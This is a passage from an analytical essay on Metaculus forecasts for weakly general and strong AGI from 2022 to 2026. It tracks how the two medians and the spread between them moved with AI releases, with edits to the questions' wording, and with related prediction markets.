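| 31 Mar 2026 | 27 Feb 2028 | Aug 2032 | 54 | 3.3 | Reported | Medium |
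| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Feb 2033 | 56 | 3.3 | Metaculus | Medium |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | 50 | 3.0 | Reported | Low |
| Jul to Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 38 | 3.9 to 4.6 | Metaculus | Low |

The question mark in early 2025 is there because the date is little more than a guess. The strong median fell from January 2032 on 22 December 2024 to April 2030 on 22 February 2025. It must have passed January 2031 between those dates, which fits the value in *Forecasting AGI*, but it may have passed that month at other times too.

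Misdating a pair does not change its spread, but it does change the ratio. If $d$ is the reading date, $m_w$ the weak median, $m_s$ the strong median and $S$ the spread, then

$$\frac{m_s - d}{m_w - d} = 1 + \frac{S}{m_w - d}.$$

A later assumed date gives a higher ratio. The late-2024 pair has a ratio of about 2.7, but using its November 2025 date would give 3.5. The same dating error changes the ratio more when the weak median is close to the assumed date, which is why the latest pair has such a wide range.

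Rounding also matters more in the early rows. The October 2022 reading is recorded only in years, so its spread could be a year longer or shorter than 144 months, but it is still far longer than any spread since 2025. The two readings from 2023 are harder to compare because the 96-month spread comes from a rounded headline and the 69-month spread comes from an article that may be from a different part of the year.

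The ratio fell from 3.9 on 30 October 2025 to 3.3 on 20 June 2026. If neither median had changed, the passage of time alone would have raised it to about 5.3.

Most of that change had happened by 20 March. Over those five months, the strong median moved about ten months earlier and the weak median about six months later.

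## How the spread moved with AI news

The record covers six periods in which both medians moved and AI was in the news. The last column of the table gives the remaining-time ratio that the passage of time alone would have produced. In the threshold model, a ratio above that figure suggests that forecasters thought AI had progressed faster than they expected, and a ratio below it suggests that they thought AI had progressed more slowly.

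| Period | Main news | Weak median | Strong median | Spread (months) | Ratio | Ratio if only time had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr to Oct 2022 | PaLM, DALL-E 2, Gato | Oct 2042 → 2028 | Mid-2057 → 2040 | 176 → 144 | 1.7 → 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Oct 2022 to 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 2028 → Jan 2026 | 2040 → Oct 2031 | 144 → 69 | 3.1 → between 3.0 and 3.8 | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Late 2024 to Feb 2025 | o3 | Oct 2027 → Oct 2026 | Jul 2032 → Apr 2030 | 57 → 42 | 2.7 → 3.1 | 2.8 |
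| Feb to Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | Oct 2026 → Oct 2027 | Apr 2030 → Jun 2033 | 42 → 68 | 3.1 → 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Nov 2025 to Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Nov 2027 → Aug 2028 | Jun 2033 → Oct 2032 | 67 → 50 | 3.8 → 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Jul to autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Aug 2028 → Sep 2027 | Oct 2032 → Nov 2030 | 50 → 38 | 3.0 → between 3.9 and 4.6 | About 3.1 |

### Spring 2022: both dates fall by more than a decade

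According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the medians about a year before the article were October 2042 for the weak question and mid-2057 for the strong one. The mid-2057 figure is the strong median missing from the 2022 row of the record.

Other accounts fit both numbers. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported on 12 April that the weak median had fallen by six years to 2036, so it must have been around 2042 shortly before. Rose Hadshar's notes from a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks record the strong median's fall, quoting a team that had seen Metaculus's AGI date drop by 15 years in a few months, to 2042. By 31 October the weak median was 2028 and the strong median was 2040.

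In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes images from descriptions, and Google presented PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, also in the news, argued that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training their models more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) linked the fall to these three systems but found its size odd. By then the weak median was at 2033, so forecasters had cut the remaining time roughly in half, even though the new systems did not look like bigger advances than GPT-3 had been.

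The shift looks even stranger under the threshold model. Moving from the April medians to the October ones requires expected growth to rise by about a fifth and AI to make, in seven months, some thirteen years of progress at the old pace. It is more plausible that forecasters had misjudged how far existing systems were from the thresholds. In a comment on Leong's post, RyanCarey pointed out that the weak question required four tasks that were "already almost solved". Someone who read the clauses for the first time that April could reasonably have moved their forecast by ten years without learning anything new about AI.

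Many people were probably reading the questions for the first time. Another commenter, basil.halperin, noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month and asked whether the old forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had joined with earlier dates. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so if those 70 newcomers also made the 70 latest forecasts, they had nearly nine tenths of the total weight and could have produced the whole shift to earlier dates alone. Astral Codex Ten suspected that alarm spreading through a small community might explain part of the shift, because many Metaculus AI forecasters read the forum LessWrong, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic post.

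In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he forecast AI better than Metaculus did, and commenters discussed whether the site had overreacted to Gato. David Johnston, who had a forecast on the question, said he had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. Gato did that, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

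This is one of the clearest cases on record of someone forecasting the criteria. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disagreed in the same thread, arguing that Metaculus should have moved earlier because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. That complaint is fair for someone forecasting general capability. But the weak question requires a unified system, and for Johnston the news was that the components had been combined. Johnston also said that he deferred somewhat to the community, so even his forecast was not based only on his own reading of the criteria.

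### ChatGPT and GPT-4: the spread halves

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Leong's pair, in which the weak date was a little over two years away, dates from ten days after GPT-4's release. The Decoder's article mentions GPT-4, so its pair is also from after that release. No pair falls between the two releases, so their effects can't be separated.

Faster expected progress alone could have shrunk the spread from 144 months to 69. If the forecasts had not changed between 31 October 2022 and late March 2023, the weak date would have been 5.3 years away and the strong date 17.3. If forecasters then expected AI to progress twice as fast, these times would halve to about 2.6 and 8.6 years, putting the medians in mid-November 2025 and mid-November 2031. The Decoder reported January 2026 and October 2031, two months later for the weak question and one month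 earlier for the strong one. The fit is about as good if the article is from later in 2023.

Leong's pair of dates fits less well. If the weak date was 2.2 years away, doubled growth or a little more would put the strong date seven or eight years away, but he put it about ten years away. His figures look more like a mixture of faster growth and a jump in capability. However, he was rounding, and he read the medians ten days after a major release, when they may still have been changing.

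Forecasters who went by the labels could also have halved both waits after a winter of excited headlines, if they kept the two in fixed proportion. The change is harder to explain if forecasters went by the criteria. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 could assemble a model car, so if forecasters expected that requirement to be met last, the strong median should have moved less than the weak one. Instead, it moved almost nine years, while the weak one moved about two and a half. Forecasters who went by the criteria could have made that change only if they expected another requirement, such as the two-hour Turing test, to be met last, or thought that language models would soon help to build better robots.

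### OpenAI's o3 and the winter of 2024–25

Between March 2023 and late 2024, the weak median slipped from January 2026 to October 2027, so it was nearly three years away at both dates.

Then OpenAI introduced two models that reason at length before they answer, o1 in September 2024 and o3 on 20 December. There is no well-dated pair from just before o1, but the evidence for o3 is better. Its most discussed result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Willison (2024) quoted François Chollet, who created the puzzles, as saying that o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with much more computing, while OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Chollet thought that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating.

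Neither Metaculus question includes these puzzles, but both medians moved. On 22 February 2025, the strong median was 4 April 2030. A copy of Anthony's question with 1,581 forecasters has a weak median of 14 October 2026. Judging by its forecaster count, this copy was made after the one with 1,554 forecasters, which has a median of 11 December 2026, and well before July 2025. The spread was 42 months if the later copy is closer to 22 February and 40 months if the earlier one is, down from 57.

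Faster growth alone again nearly accounts for the change. Without any revision, the strong date would have been 7.4 years away on 22 February, but it was 5.1 years away, about 31% less. The same percentage cut would put the weak date in late December 2026. The dates on the two copies of the weak question are two to ten weeks earlier.

After news about puzzles, mathematics and programming, the strong median moved by 28 months, also more than twice as far as the weak median. This was the second time that the median for the question involving a robot moved further in response to a system without a body.

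The medians also responded slowly. Two days after the announcement, the strong median was about where it had been in early December. It fell by 21 months over the next two months, as 62 people joined the question. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January, so some of that fall may be due to R1. A survey that was running at the time gives evidence of a quicker response. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked people to predict that year's benchmark scores, and those who answered after the o3 announcement were generally more bullish than those who answered before it. They were different people, however, so as with the median, the difference could also partly come from a change in who was answering.

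### 2025: later dates during rapid progress

By 9 August 2025 the strong median was back at July 2032, 27 months later than in February, and the weak median had moved to April or May 2027. If forecasters had simply lowered their expected growth by a third, the strong median's move would imply a weak median of mid-May 2027, so they seem to have reversed the o3 revision in much the same proportions.

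GPT-5 disappointed many users, but it can hardly explain a shift that was complete two days after OpenAI released it on 7 August. It may have contributed to the next shift. By the end of October, the weak median had moved six months later and the strong median eleven months later. The ratio fell slightly, from 4.2 to 3.9, although passing time alone would have raised it to about 4.6. Forecasters seem to have thought that AI was behind where it should have been by then and was also slowing down.

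Metaculus users' dates moved later in a year when AI beat most predictions, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the medians follow capability closely. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025. He thinks his early forecasts were too low because it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he had often settled for a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Metaculus users may have done something similar.

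FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked well-known forecasters whose definitions of AGI were roughly "most purely cognitive labor is automatable". From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, as did Metaculus. Todd was the only one who moved earlier over the year.

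Some of these people had reasons unrelated to any Metaculus clause. Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which published a new forecasting model in December 2025. 一色 explained in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the new model accounts for power shortages, data centre delays and limits on chip supply, and that its dates were about four years later than the old model's. None of the forecasters in the tracker had to account for a clause about *Montezuma's Revenge*. A shared view of AI progress, or a shared mood about AGI, explains the shift to later dates in 2025 better than eight separate clauses do, since these forecasters moved in the same direction as the two Metaculus medians.

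### Early 2026: the medians move in opposite directions

The agreement broke down over the winter. Between November 2025 and 26 July 2026, the strong median moved eight months earlier and the weak median nine months later, so the spread fell from 67 months to 50. The ratio fell from 3.8 to 3.0, when it should have risen to 5.3.

Other forecasters had come to expect faster progress. In FutureSearch's tracker, everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave their reasons in unusual detail in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They were predicting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Lifland relied on the time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can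 complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he cut the horizon he thought necessary for this milestone from three years to one. In the threshold model, he raised the growth rate and lowered the threshold.

The strong median's sharp drop between late February and mid-March looks like part of the same revision. On a capability view, the weak median should have moved earlier too. The narrower spread implies growth about 35% faster than forecasters expected in November, which would have put the July medians at July 2027 and August 2031, about 13 months earlier than they actually were. To explain this, a capability forecaster would have to believe that AI was progressing a third faster and had also fallen a year and a half behind schedule.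 It is hard to think of any news from early 2026 that would support both beliefs.

Since both dates are late by the same amount, forecasters may have expected both faster progress and a longer delay before anyone shows that a system meets the criteria. As months pass and no company runs its best model on an Atari game, a careful reader of the rules should push the date back. The weak median behaved much like this, staying between 1.9 and 2.1 years away at all six readings from the end of October 2025 to late July 2026. Someone who gives the question just under a 3% chance of resolving each month, whatever has happened so far, will always put the median two years ahead. That forecast would be sensible if the capability is nearly there and the wait is for a demonstration, a developers' statement or a ruling.

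A forecaster who goes by the label might also say "about two years" every time out of habit. But many people were more excited about AI in spring 2026 than in autumn 2025, and a forecast based on the words "weakly general" should have reflected that.

The weak median's nine-month shift is firmer evidence than the strong median's eight-month shift, because the strong median's net change depends heavily on the months compared. The strong median was August 2032 in March, February 2033 in June and October 2032 in July. The best-dated pairs of medians, from the end of October and 20 March, still show the same pattern.

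### After GPT-6 Astra: both dates fall again

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September 2026. The latest Metaculus median is 3 September 2027 for the weak question, almost a year earlier than in July, and 8 November 2030 for the strong one, about two years earlier than in July. This copy of the medians could still date from August, before the release. Todd lists other news from those weeks that could have moved forecasters. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September, and that month OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Mathematicians have yet to verify the solution. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an open problem of that kind in about 2054.

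In the threshold model, matching the new medians requires growth about 30% faster than in July and a jump worth about eight months of progress. Unlike the combination for early 2026, this one makes sense, because a single impressive model could lead people to believe in both. It fits the criteria less well, because solving a famous open problem doesn't help a system meet the model car clause or the SAT clause, which existing models could probably meet already. It could matter indirectly if people now expected developers to declare that their systems met every clause.

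In August 2025 the middle half of the strong forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. In the latest copy it runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The lower quartile is now four months later, while the median is 20 months earlier. But if the copy is from mid-September, the time remaining until the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile has fallen by similar proportions, between 34% and 40%, as would happen if people had revised their view of the general pace.

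The community's forecast of the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence fell by a third, from 42.2 months in the late-2024 copy of Anthony's question to 28.1 months in the latest list. The spread between the weak and strong AGI medians also fell by a third, from 57 months to 38. Faster progress would produce this result if it shortened every interval by the same proportion. But the two don't always move together, since the forum post that called these timelines inconsistent had found the same 57-month spread alongside a wait of under 26 months. The question about the wait also has only 357 forecasters.

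### The ratio has hardly risen in four years

A change in forecasters' general view of AI progress seems to explain several of these periods individually, but it doesn't fit them well together. In the threshold model, the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one should climb steeply as the weak threshold gets near. In October 2022 the waits were about 5.7 years for the weak threshold and 17.7 years for the stricter one. Four years of progress at the pace people then expected would have left about 1.8 and 13.8 years, a ratio of 7.7. Since forecasters later decided that progress was faster than that, the ratio should be higher still, or AI should already have passed the weak threshold.

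Every reasonably well-dated pair since October 2022 has a ratio between 2.7 and 4.6, except Leong's, which is rounded. Under the model, AI has barely moved closer to either threshold since before ChatGPT.

Nobody believes that, so forecasters must be doing something else as well. Capability forecasters may keep raising their thresholds. The Decoder cites the computer scientist Larry Tesler's "AI effect", the tendency to define AI as whatever computers can't do yet, which would have this result. Or forecasters may read the clauses and keep postponing the weak date because nobody has demonstrated the Atari game. In that case the ratio stayed steady partly by luck, because the strong date had to move closer at the right speed. The label explanation requires the least luck, because people who place weakly general AI a quarter to a third of the way to AGI will produce a ratio of three to four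 every time they are asked.

However, this range of ratios allows quite different forecasts. If the weak date is two years away, a ratio of 2.7 puts the strong date 5.4 years away, and a ratio of 4.6 puts it 9.2 years away.

### How far news can explain the medians

The six periods are not six independent tests, because most of them share a reading with the next. If the weak median for February 2025 is wrong, it distorts both the fall before it and the rise after it. Similarly, if the July 2026 pair was recorded in a different month, both the opposite movements and the fall that followed could look different.

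Any movement is also easy to explain after the fact. The weak median rose 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021, more than most of the moves in the table, without correspondingly bad news. In a comment on Leong's 2022 post, Greg_Colbourn guessed that forecasters had been waiting for GPT-4 and losing hope. That may be right, but almost any movement could be explained by pointing to an event that didn't happen.

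AGI forecasts can change well before or long after the news they respond to. In December 2022, dschwarz posted the question *When will GPT-4 be announced?* on Metaculus, and the community's final estimate was four days later than the actual date. Anyone who had heard good things about the model could have changed their AGI forecast weeks before it came out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi described many people moving their forecasts earlier in late 2026 after a METR report, and complained that they should have "made a lot of these updates months ago", since the AI companies had already described how fast they were moving. A median that moves earlier in the week of a report may therefore reflect progress from the previous spring.

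Agreement with other forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's forecasts. One team in the 2022 tournament argued that it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had thought hard about the subject, including the Metaculus community. FutureSearch's tracker counts Metaculus as one of its forecasters and assigns every revision to one of four points in time, so readers can't tell from it who moved first. The median on the stricter question can also move without any AI news, if someone edits a clause in the question or shortens the range of possible answers.

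## Cases where the wording changed or stayed fixed

Metaculus has made at least three edits that might separate the effect of the wording from the effect of AI news. It renamed the weak question, loosened one clause of the strong question and shortened the range of dates that the strong question accepts. None of these edits has an exact date.

### A new name for the weak question

Metaculus replaced "Artificial General Intelligence system" with "weakly general AI system" in the weak question but kept the four clauses. Only people who were forecasting the label rather than the clauses had a reason to move their forecasts to an earlier date.

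Two Astral Codex Ten posts help date the change. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a question about the "first AGI". By 18 April 2022, the blog was using the new name, in a passage quoted in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). The change probably came in those fourteen months, although people were still writing about the "first AGI" in April 2022. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) also has the new name, but its only date is January 2020, when the question opened.

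The median was 2036 in February 2021, 2047 by October and about 2042 the following spring, before it dropped to 2033 in April. If Metaculus renamed the question before October 2021, the median may well have been moving later at the time, whereas the label explanation predicts a move earlier. A renaming in April 2022 would fit that explanation, but the news about PaLM and DALL-E 2 came in the same weeks and could also explain the drop.

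Knowing the exact day of a title change would help only if the new title shifted the median by years, because a smaller shift would not stand out from the median's other swings. According to *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*, the median was November 2032 at about 2 p.m. on 19 April 2022. Less than three hours later it was 14 June 2032, and two months after that it was 9 January 2029.

The strong question could serve as a control, since AI news should affect both medians. With $m_w$ and $m_s$ for the weak and strong medians, the effect of the title is roughly

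$$(m_w^{\text{after}} - m_w^{\text{before}}) - (m_s^{\text{after}} - m_s^{\text{before}}).$$

Anyone with the date of the change and the full history from the Metaculus API could calculate this. But Metaculus may have renamed the strong question too. The web address of one copy still includes "first artificial general intelligence system", although the title on the page is now "first general AI system". If both questions lost the term AGI on the same day, the calculation would measure only the effect of adding "weakly".

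Commentators easily went from the question's clauses back to its label. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* listed all four clauses and noted that they were easier than full human-level intelligence, but a few paragraphs later it discussed whether users "weren't kidding when they predicted AGI by 2036". After the change, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* jokingly called the median the date of "the apocalypse". These examples show that a milder name doesn't stop readers from thinking of something much bigger, but they don't show what forecasters had in mind.

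### A looser clause on expert knowledge

Metaculus removed the minimum score of 75% in every MMLU subject from the strong question's knowledge clause, probably between early 2025 and February 2026. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question, dated 26 February 2026, doesn't include the minimum, but an earlier comment on a Manifold market does. The comment is apparently from early 2025, since people in the same thread were discussing Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released that February.

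Removing a condition can only make a question easier, so the edit should have made the strong median earlier or left it unchanged. Over that year the median instead rose by three years, from April 2030 to April 2033, so something else was clearly having a much larger effect.

The 75% floor could have excluded even a system that answered every question correctly, if the answer key for one subject contained enough errors. Even so, the edit should have had only a small effect on the forecast of anyone who expected the model car requirement to be met last. Suppose the edit raised forecasters' estimate of the chance that some system would meet the knowledge clause by July 2032 from 97% to 99%. If the clauses are independent, the chance that the whole question has resolved by then rises from 50% to about 51%.

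In August 2025 the combined forecast on Metaculus had a quarter of its probability between late November 2027 and July 2032, an average of about 0.45 percentage points a month. At that rate, one extra percentage point would bring the median forward by two or three months. The median for the strong question moved seven months earlier between 26 February and 15 March 2026, although the knowledge clause has the same wording in both of Longterm Wiki's copies. An effect of two or three months would be indistinguishable from shifts like that.

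### A shorter range of dates

The strong question was due to close in December 2199 until at least October 2025. By February 2026 Metaculus had changed the closing date to January 2080, and the date axis in Longterm Wiki's copy ends in 2079. The new closing date does not change the resolution criteria, but it could still move the median.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the combined forecast lies after 2080. If Metaculus keeps that share as "later than the range", the median stays put. If it discards the share and scales up the rest to make 100%, the new median $m'$ is the date at which the old cumulative forecast $F$ satisfied

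$$F(m') = \frac{1-q}{2}.$$

With $q$ at 10%, for example, the new median is the date at the old 45% point. The upper quartile moves further because it shifts from the old 75% point to the old 67.5% point, and the curve is flatter there. The table applies this to the August 2025 forecast, with the probability spread evenly between neighbouring quartiles.

| Probability after 2080 | Median moves earlier by | Upper quartile moves earlier by |
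|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 11 months | 34 months |
| 18% | 20 months | 61 months |

All of these shifts could happen without anyone changing their mind. They would also narrow the spread whether or not the weak question kept its long range, because less of the weak forecast is likely to lie that far out.

The strong median moved only two months earlier between the end of October 2025 and 26 February 2026. Metaculus may have kept the probability on late dates, which would be natural on a site that already reported a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199. Or forecasters may have been moving to later dates at the same time, which would hide the shift. Metaculus can't have kept each forecast's relative position on an evenly spaced axis, since that would have turned a median of June 2033 into one in mid-2024.

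Between August 2025 and the latest copy from Metaculus, the median moved 20 months earlier and the upper quartile moved 62 months earlier. Faster expected progress is still the better explanation for most of this shift, although the shift resembles the bottom row of the table. For the shorter range to explain all of it, 18% of the August forecast would have to lie after 2080, leaving only 7% for the nearly four decades from December 2041. If the shorter range had caused a shift that large, it should also have been visible by February.

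The new, shorter range could have a slower effect through the slider. Someone with only a vague idea of the date, who puts the peak a quarter of the way along, would choose 2065 with the old range and 2035 with the new one. Forecasts from only about 40 people using the new range would be enough to change the median much, so this might account for part of the fall in March 2026.

By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast that has not been updated for a tenth of the question's lifetime. For the strong question, the earlier closing date cut that period from eighteen years to about six. If the rule applies to forecasts from before the change, those not updated since August 2020 would have begun to expire around the end of July 2026. This should hardly move the median, because the recency weights had already reduced these forecasts' influence to almost nothing.

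### A copy that kept the old text

Manifold's copy of the strong question still has the 75% floor, so it might suggest what would have happened without the edit. Its expected year moved about four months later, from 2036.04 in April 2025 to 2036.38 a year later. The Metaculus median moved 28 months later over a similar period, from April 2030 in February 2025 to August 2032 in March 2026.

The two figures from spring 2026 are almost four years apart, but the whole gap could come from comparing a mean with a median. The mean of the August 2025 Metaculus forecast can be estimated from its quartiles by spreading the probability evenly within each of the first three quarters of the distribution and assuming an average date for the last. An average of 2051 in the last quarter gives an overall mean of 2036.4, and an average of 2060 gives about 2038.5. Manifold's traders could therefore agree with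 Metaculus, or even expect AGI slightly sooner.

The market is also tiny. Both copies show 23 traders, so apparently nobody new joined in a year, and the price can stay where the last trader left it. It didn't follow Metaculus to later dates in 2025, when many well-known forecasters were also moving later. Since the price didn't respond to those changes, we can't use it to judge whether traders would have cared about the 75% floor.

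It is also unclear whether the old wording still applies on Manifold. The description there includes the old clause, but also a promise to resolve "according to the same criteria" as the Metaculus question. A trader who noticed the difference would have to guess which version applies.

### Questions about a single clause

If forecasters pay attention to individual clauses, the forecast for one clause should help predict the forecast for the whole question. Metaculus asks separately about the strong question's knowledge clause in *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020). The median was 28 July 2025 in a copy from July and 18 August 2025 in a copy from August. In both months, the 85 or so forecasters thought it about as likely as not that a system had already achieved this competency.

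The strong median at the time was July 2032, seven years later. It was 27 months later than it had been in February, even though forecasters thought that one of the question's four clauses had been met or soon would be. Someone forecasting the criteria would see no contradiction if they expected the robot or the long Turing test to come last. A capability forecaster would also have had little reason to react, because AI had been close to the 90% mark for a while, with OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring 88.7% in 2024.

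*Montezuma's Revenge* is more revealing because so many people name it as the weak question's last obstacle. The table follows the question with the 30-minute limit.

| Copy of the game question | Median for the game | Time from the copy to the median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27 July 2025 | About 7 months |
| May 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 8 or 9 months |
| October 2025 | 28 February 2026 | 4 or 5 months |
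| November 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 5 or 6 months |

The first two rows come from a Metaculus page and a later copy of it. The October figure comes from the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) and may be slightly out of date. Between the first and last rows, the date for the game slipped by nine months, and the weak median slipped by about eleven months, from December 2026 to November 2027. Forecasters on the weak question may have been waiting for the game, but a general change of mood explains this just as well, because the strong median also slipped and the strong question has no Atari clause.

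An older case suggests the opposite. In early 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked for the highest score AI would have reached in the game two years later without built-in knowledge of it. The community's median forecast was 1.08 million points. The actual answer was 43,791, the bottom of the question's range, so the record had probably not changed.

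During almost the same two years, the weak median went from 2036 to 30 October 2027. Forecasters brought the date forward by about eight years without any apparent progress on the game, which would make little sense if they had expected the game to be the last clause met. They might have believed that a large general model would find the game easy once somebody tried, but that is more a belief about capability than a reading of the clause. A high score is also not quite the same as exploring all 24 rooms, and only 35 people forecast the score.

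Metaculus forecasters have long expected AI to beat Montezuma's Revenge soon. The last estimate for *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) was June 2019, from 90 forecasters.

By 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick was saying that AI had arguably met every requirement of the weak AGI question except the game. According to Blockchain News's report of his posts, GPT-3 had handled the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 had scored about 75% on the SAT, yet forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The paraphrase gets the mathematics clause slightly wrong, because the clause requires a score at the 75th percentile of students, not 75% accuracy.

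The weak median in June 2026 was later than the one in December 2022 but earlier than the one in July 2022. It was 21 March 2029 in July 2022, and 30 October 2027 on 9 December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. In June 2026 it was 23 June 2028. The most recent median, 3 September 2027, is earlier than all three. Still, the mid-2026 date was close to the late-2022 one, even though AI had made progress on most of the clauses in between. If Mollick is right about the other three, forecasters were mainly waiting for the game or for somebody to demonstrate all four in one system.

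### Markets on the label itself

A few markets are about whether people will use the word AGI. One market, on whether the strong question is too weak, resolves "yes" if the market's creator finds it absurd to call the system that satisfies the strong question AGI. If he is unsure, he may resolve the market to a percentage based on a poll of AI safety researchers he likes. As a rough test, he will consider whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

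Because a split decision pays half, the 76% price on Manifold is an expected payout, not exactly the probability that the market's creator finds the label absurd. A trader who gave that outcome 60% and a split decision 32% would also arrive at 76%. If the traders are right, forecasts of when the label will apply should be later than forecasts of when the criteria will be met, at least among people who use AGI in the creator's demanding sense.

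Real money offers a better test of whether traders notice wording. Early in 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27% and 24%. Manifold's traders gave only 14% to AGI actually arriving by the end of the year, under a definition based on performing any intellectual task that a human can. The announcement markets covered one company and Manifold covered all of them, so a crowd that expected only honest announcements should have put the first figure below the second. For a single crowd with consistent beliefs,

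$$P(\text{announcement without AGI}) \ge P(\text{announcement}) - P(\text{AGI}).$$

At Kalshi's price, that comes to at least ten percentage points for a premature announcement. The exact figure means little, because these were three different crowds and Manifold uses play money. But the prices are what we would expect if traders read "announces" and "arrives" as different events and thought a company might use the term for marketing. Traders who looked only at the term "AGI" and ignored the rest of the wording would have had no reason to price them so differently.

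Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as "no", and so did another Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI.

Some capability markets try to exclude company claims. The creator of one Manifold market wanted to predict when AI could work as a drop-in replacement for remote staff, and warned that he would "err on the side of disbelieving" executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman. He left out robotics but required a long adversarial Turing test. A commenter objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI. The creator suggested having the human participants also pretend to be AIs, so that judges could look only for missing abilities. He asked people not to trade until they had settled questions like this.

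Markets on AGI announcements can also be hard to resolve. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition. Whoever resolves a market on an official OpenAI announcement would have to decide whether a president speaking "personally" counts, and Huang's company didn't build the model. Neither statement alone would resolve the weak or strong question. A developers' statement can resolve either question, but only if the developers say that their system meets the written criteria, not just that it is AGI.

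## Causes of a spread other than wording

Even if every forecaster read every clause, the two medians could still be years apart because of arithmetic or because of who answered each question. The clearest sign of this is a mismatch reported in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*. The two medians were about 57 months apart, but forecasters expected superintelligence only 25.8 months after weak AGI when asked about the interval directly in casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021).

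### A harder target with a shorter wait

Superintelligence ought to take longer than general AI. Metaculus has defined a superintelligent AI as one that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best person in that field, or can learn to within seven days. Its examples include Nobel-level science and professional sport. This definition very likely belongs to the interval question, which opened on 30 December 2021 and was tagged by casens with "Nobel Prize" and "RoboCup", a football contest for robots. The strong question is much easier to satisfy. In Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026, the robotics clause requires only one successful assembly of the model car, which many hobbyists could do.

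A system that matched the best humans at everything could presumably build the Ferrari, pass the Turing test and answer the exam questions. So in any particular future, the wait for superintelligence should be at least as long as the wait for the strong criteria. If the two questions share a definition, the waits should be equal. Neither reading explains why the wait for superintelligence would be shorter.

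The definitions do leave some room for a difference. The wait would be shorter if it were measured from a more demanding "weak AGI" than the weak question's. The interval title also has the word "created", whereas the strong question requires a public demonstration, a developers' statement or a ruling. A company could therefore have a superintelligence in its laboratory while the strong question was still open.

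The poster did not just catch the site on a bad day.

| When | Strong median minus weak median (months) | Forecast wait for superintelligence (months) | Mismatch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, undated | 57 | 25.8 | 31 |
| November 2024 | 57 | 42.2 | 15 |
| July and August 2025 | 63 | 29.9 | 33 |
| 30 October 2025 | 68 | 32.8 | 35 |
| 20 March 2026 | 52 | 34.5 | 18 |
| July to October 2026 | 38 | 28.1 | 10 |

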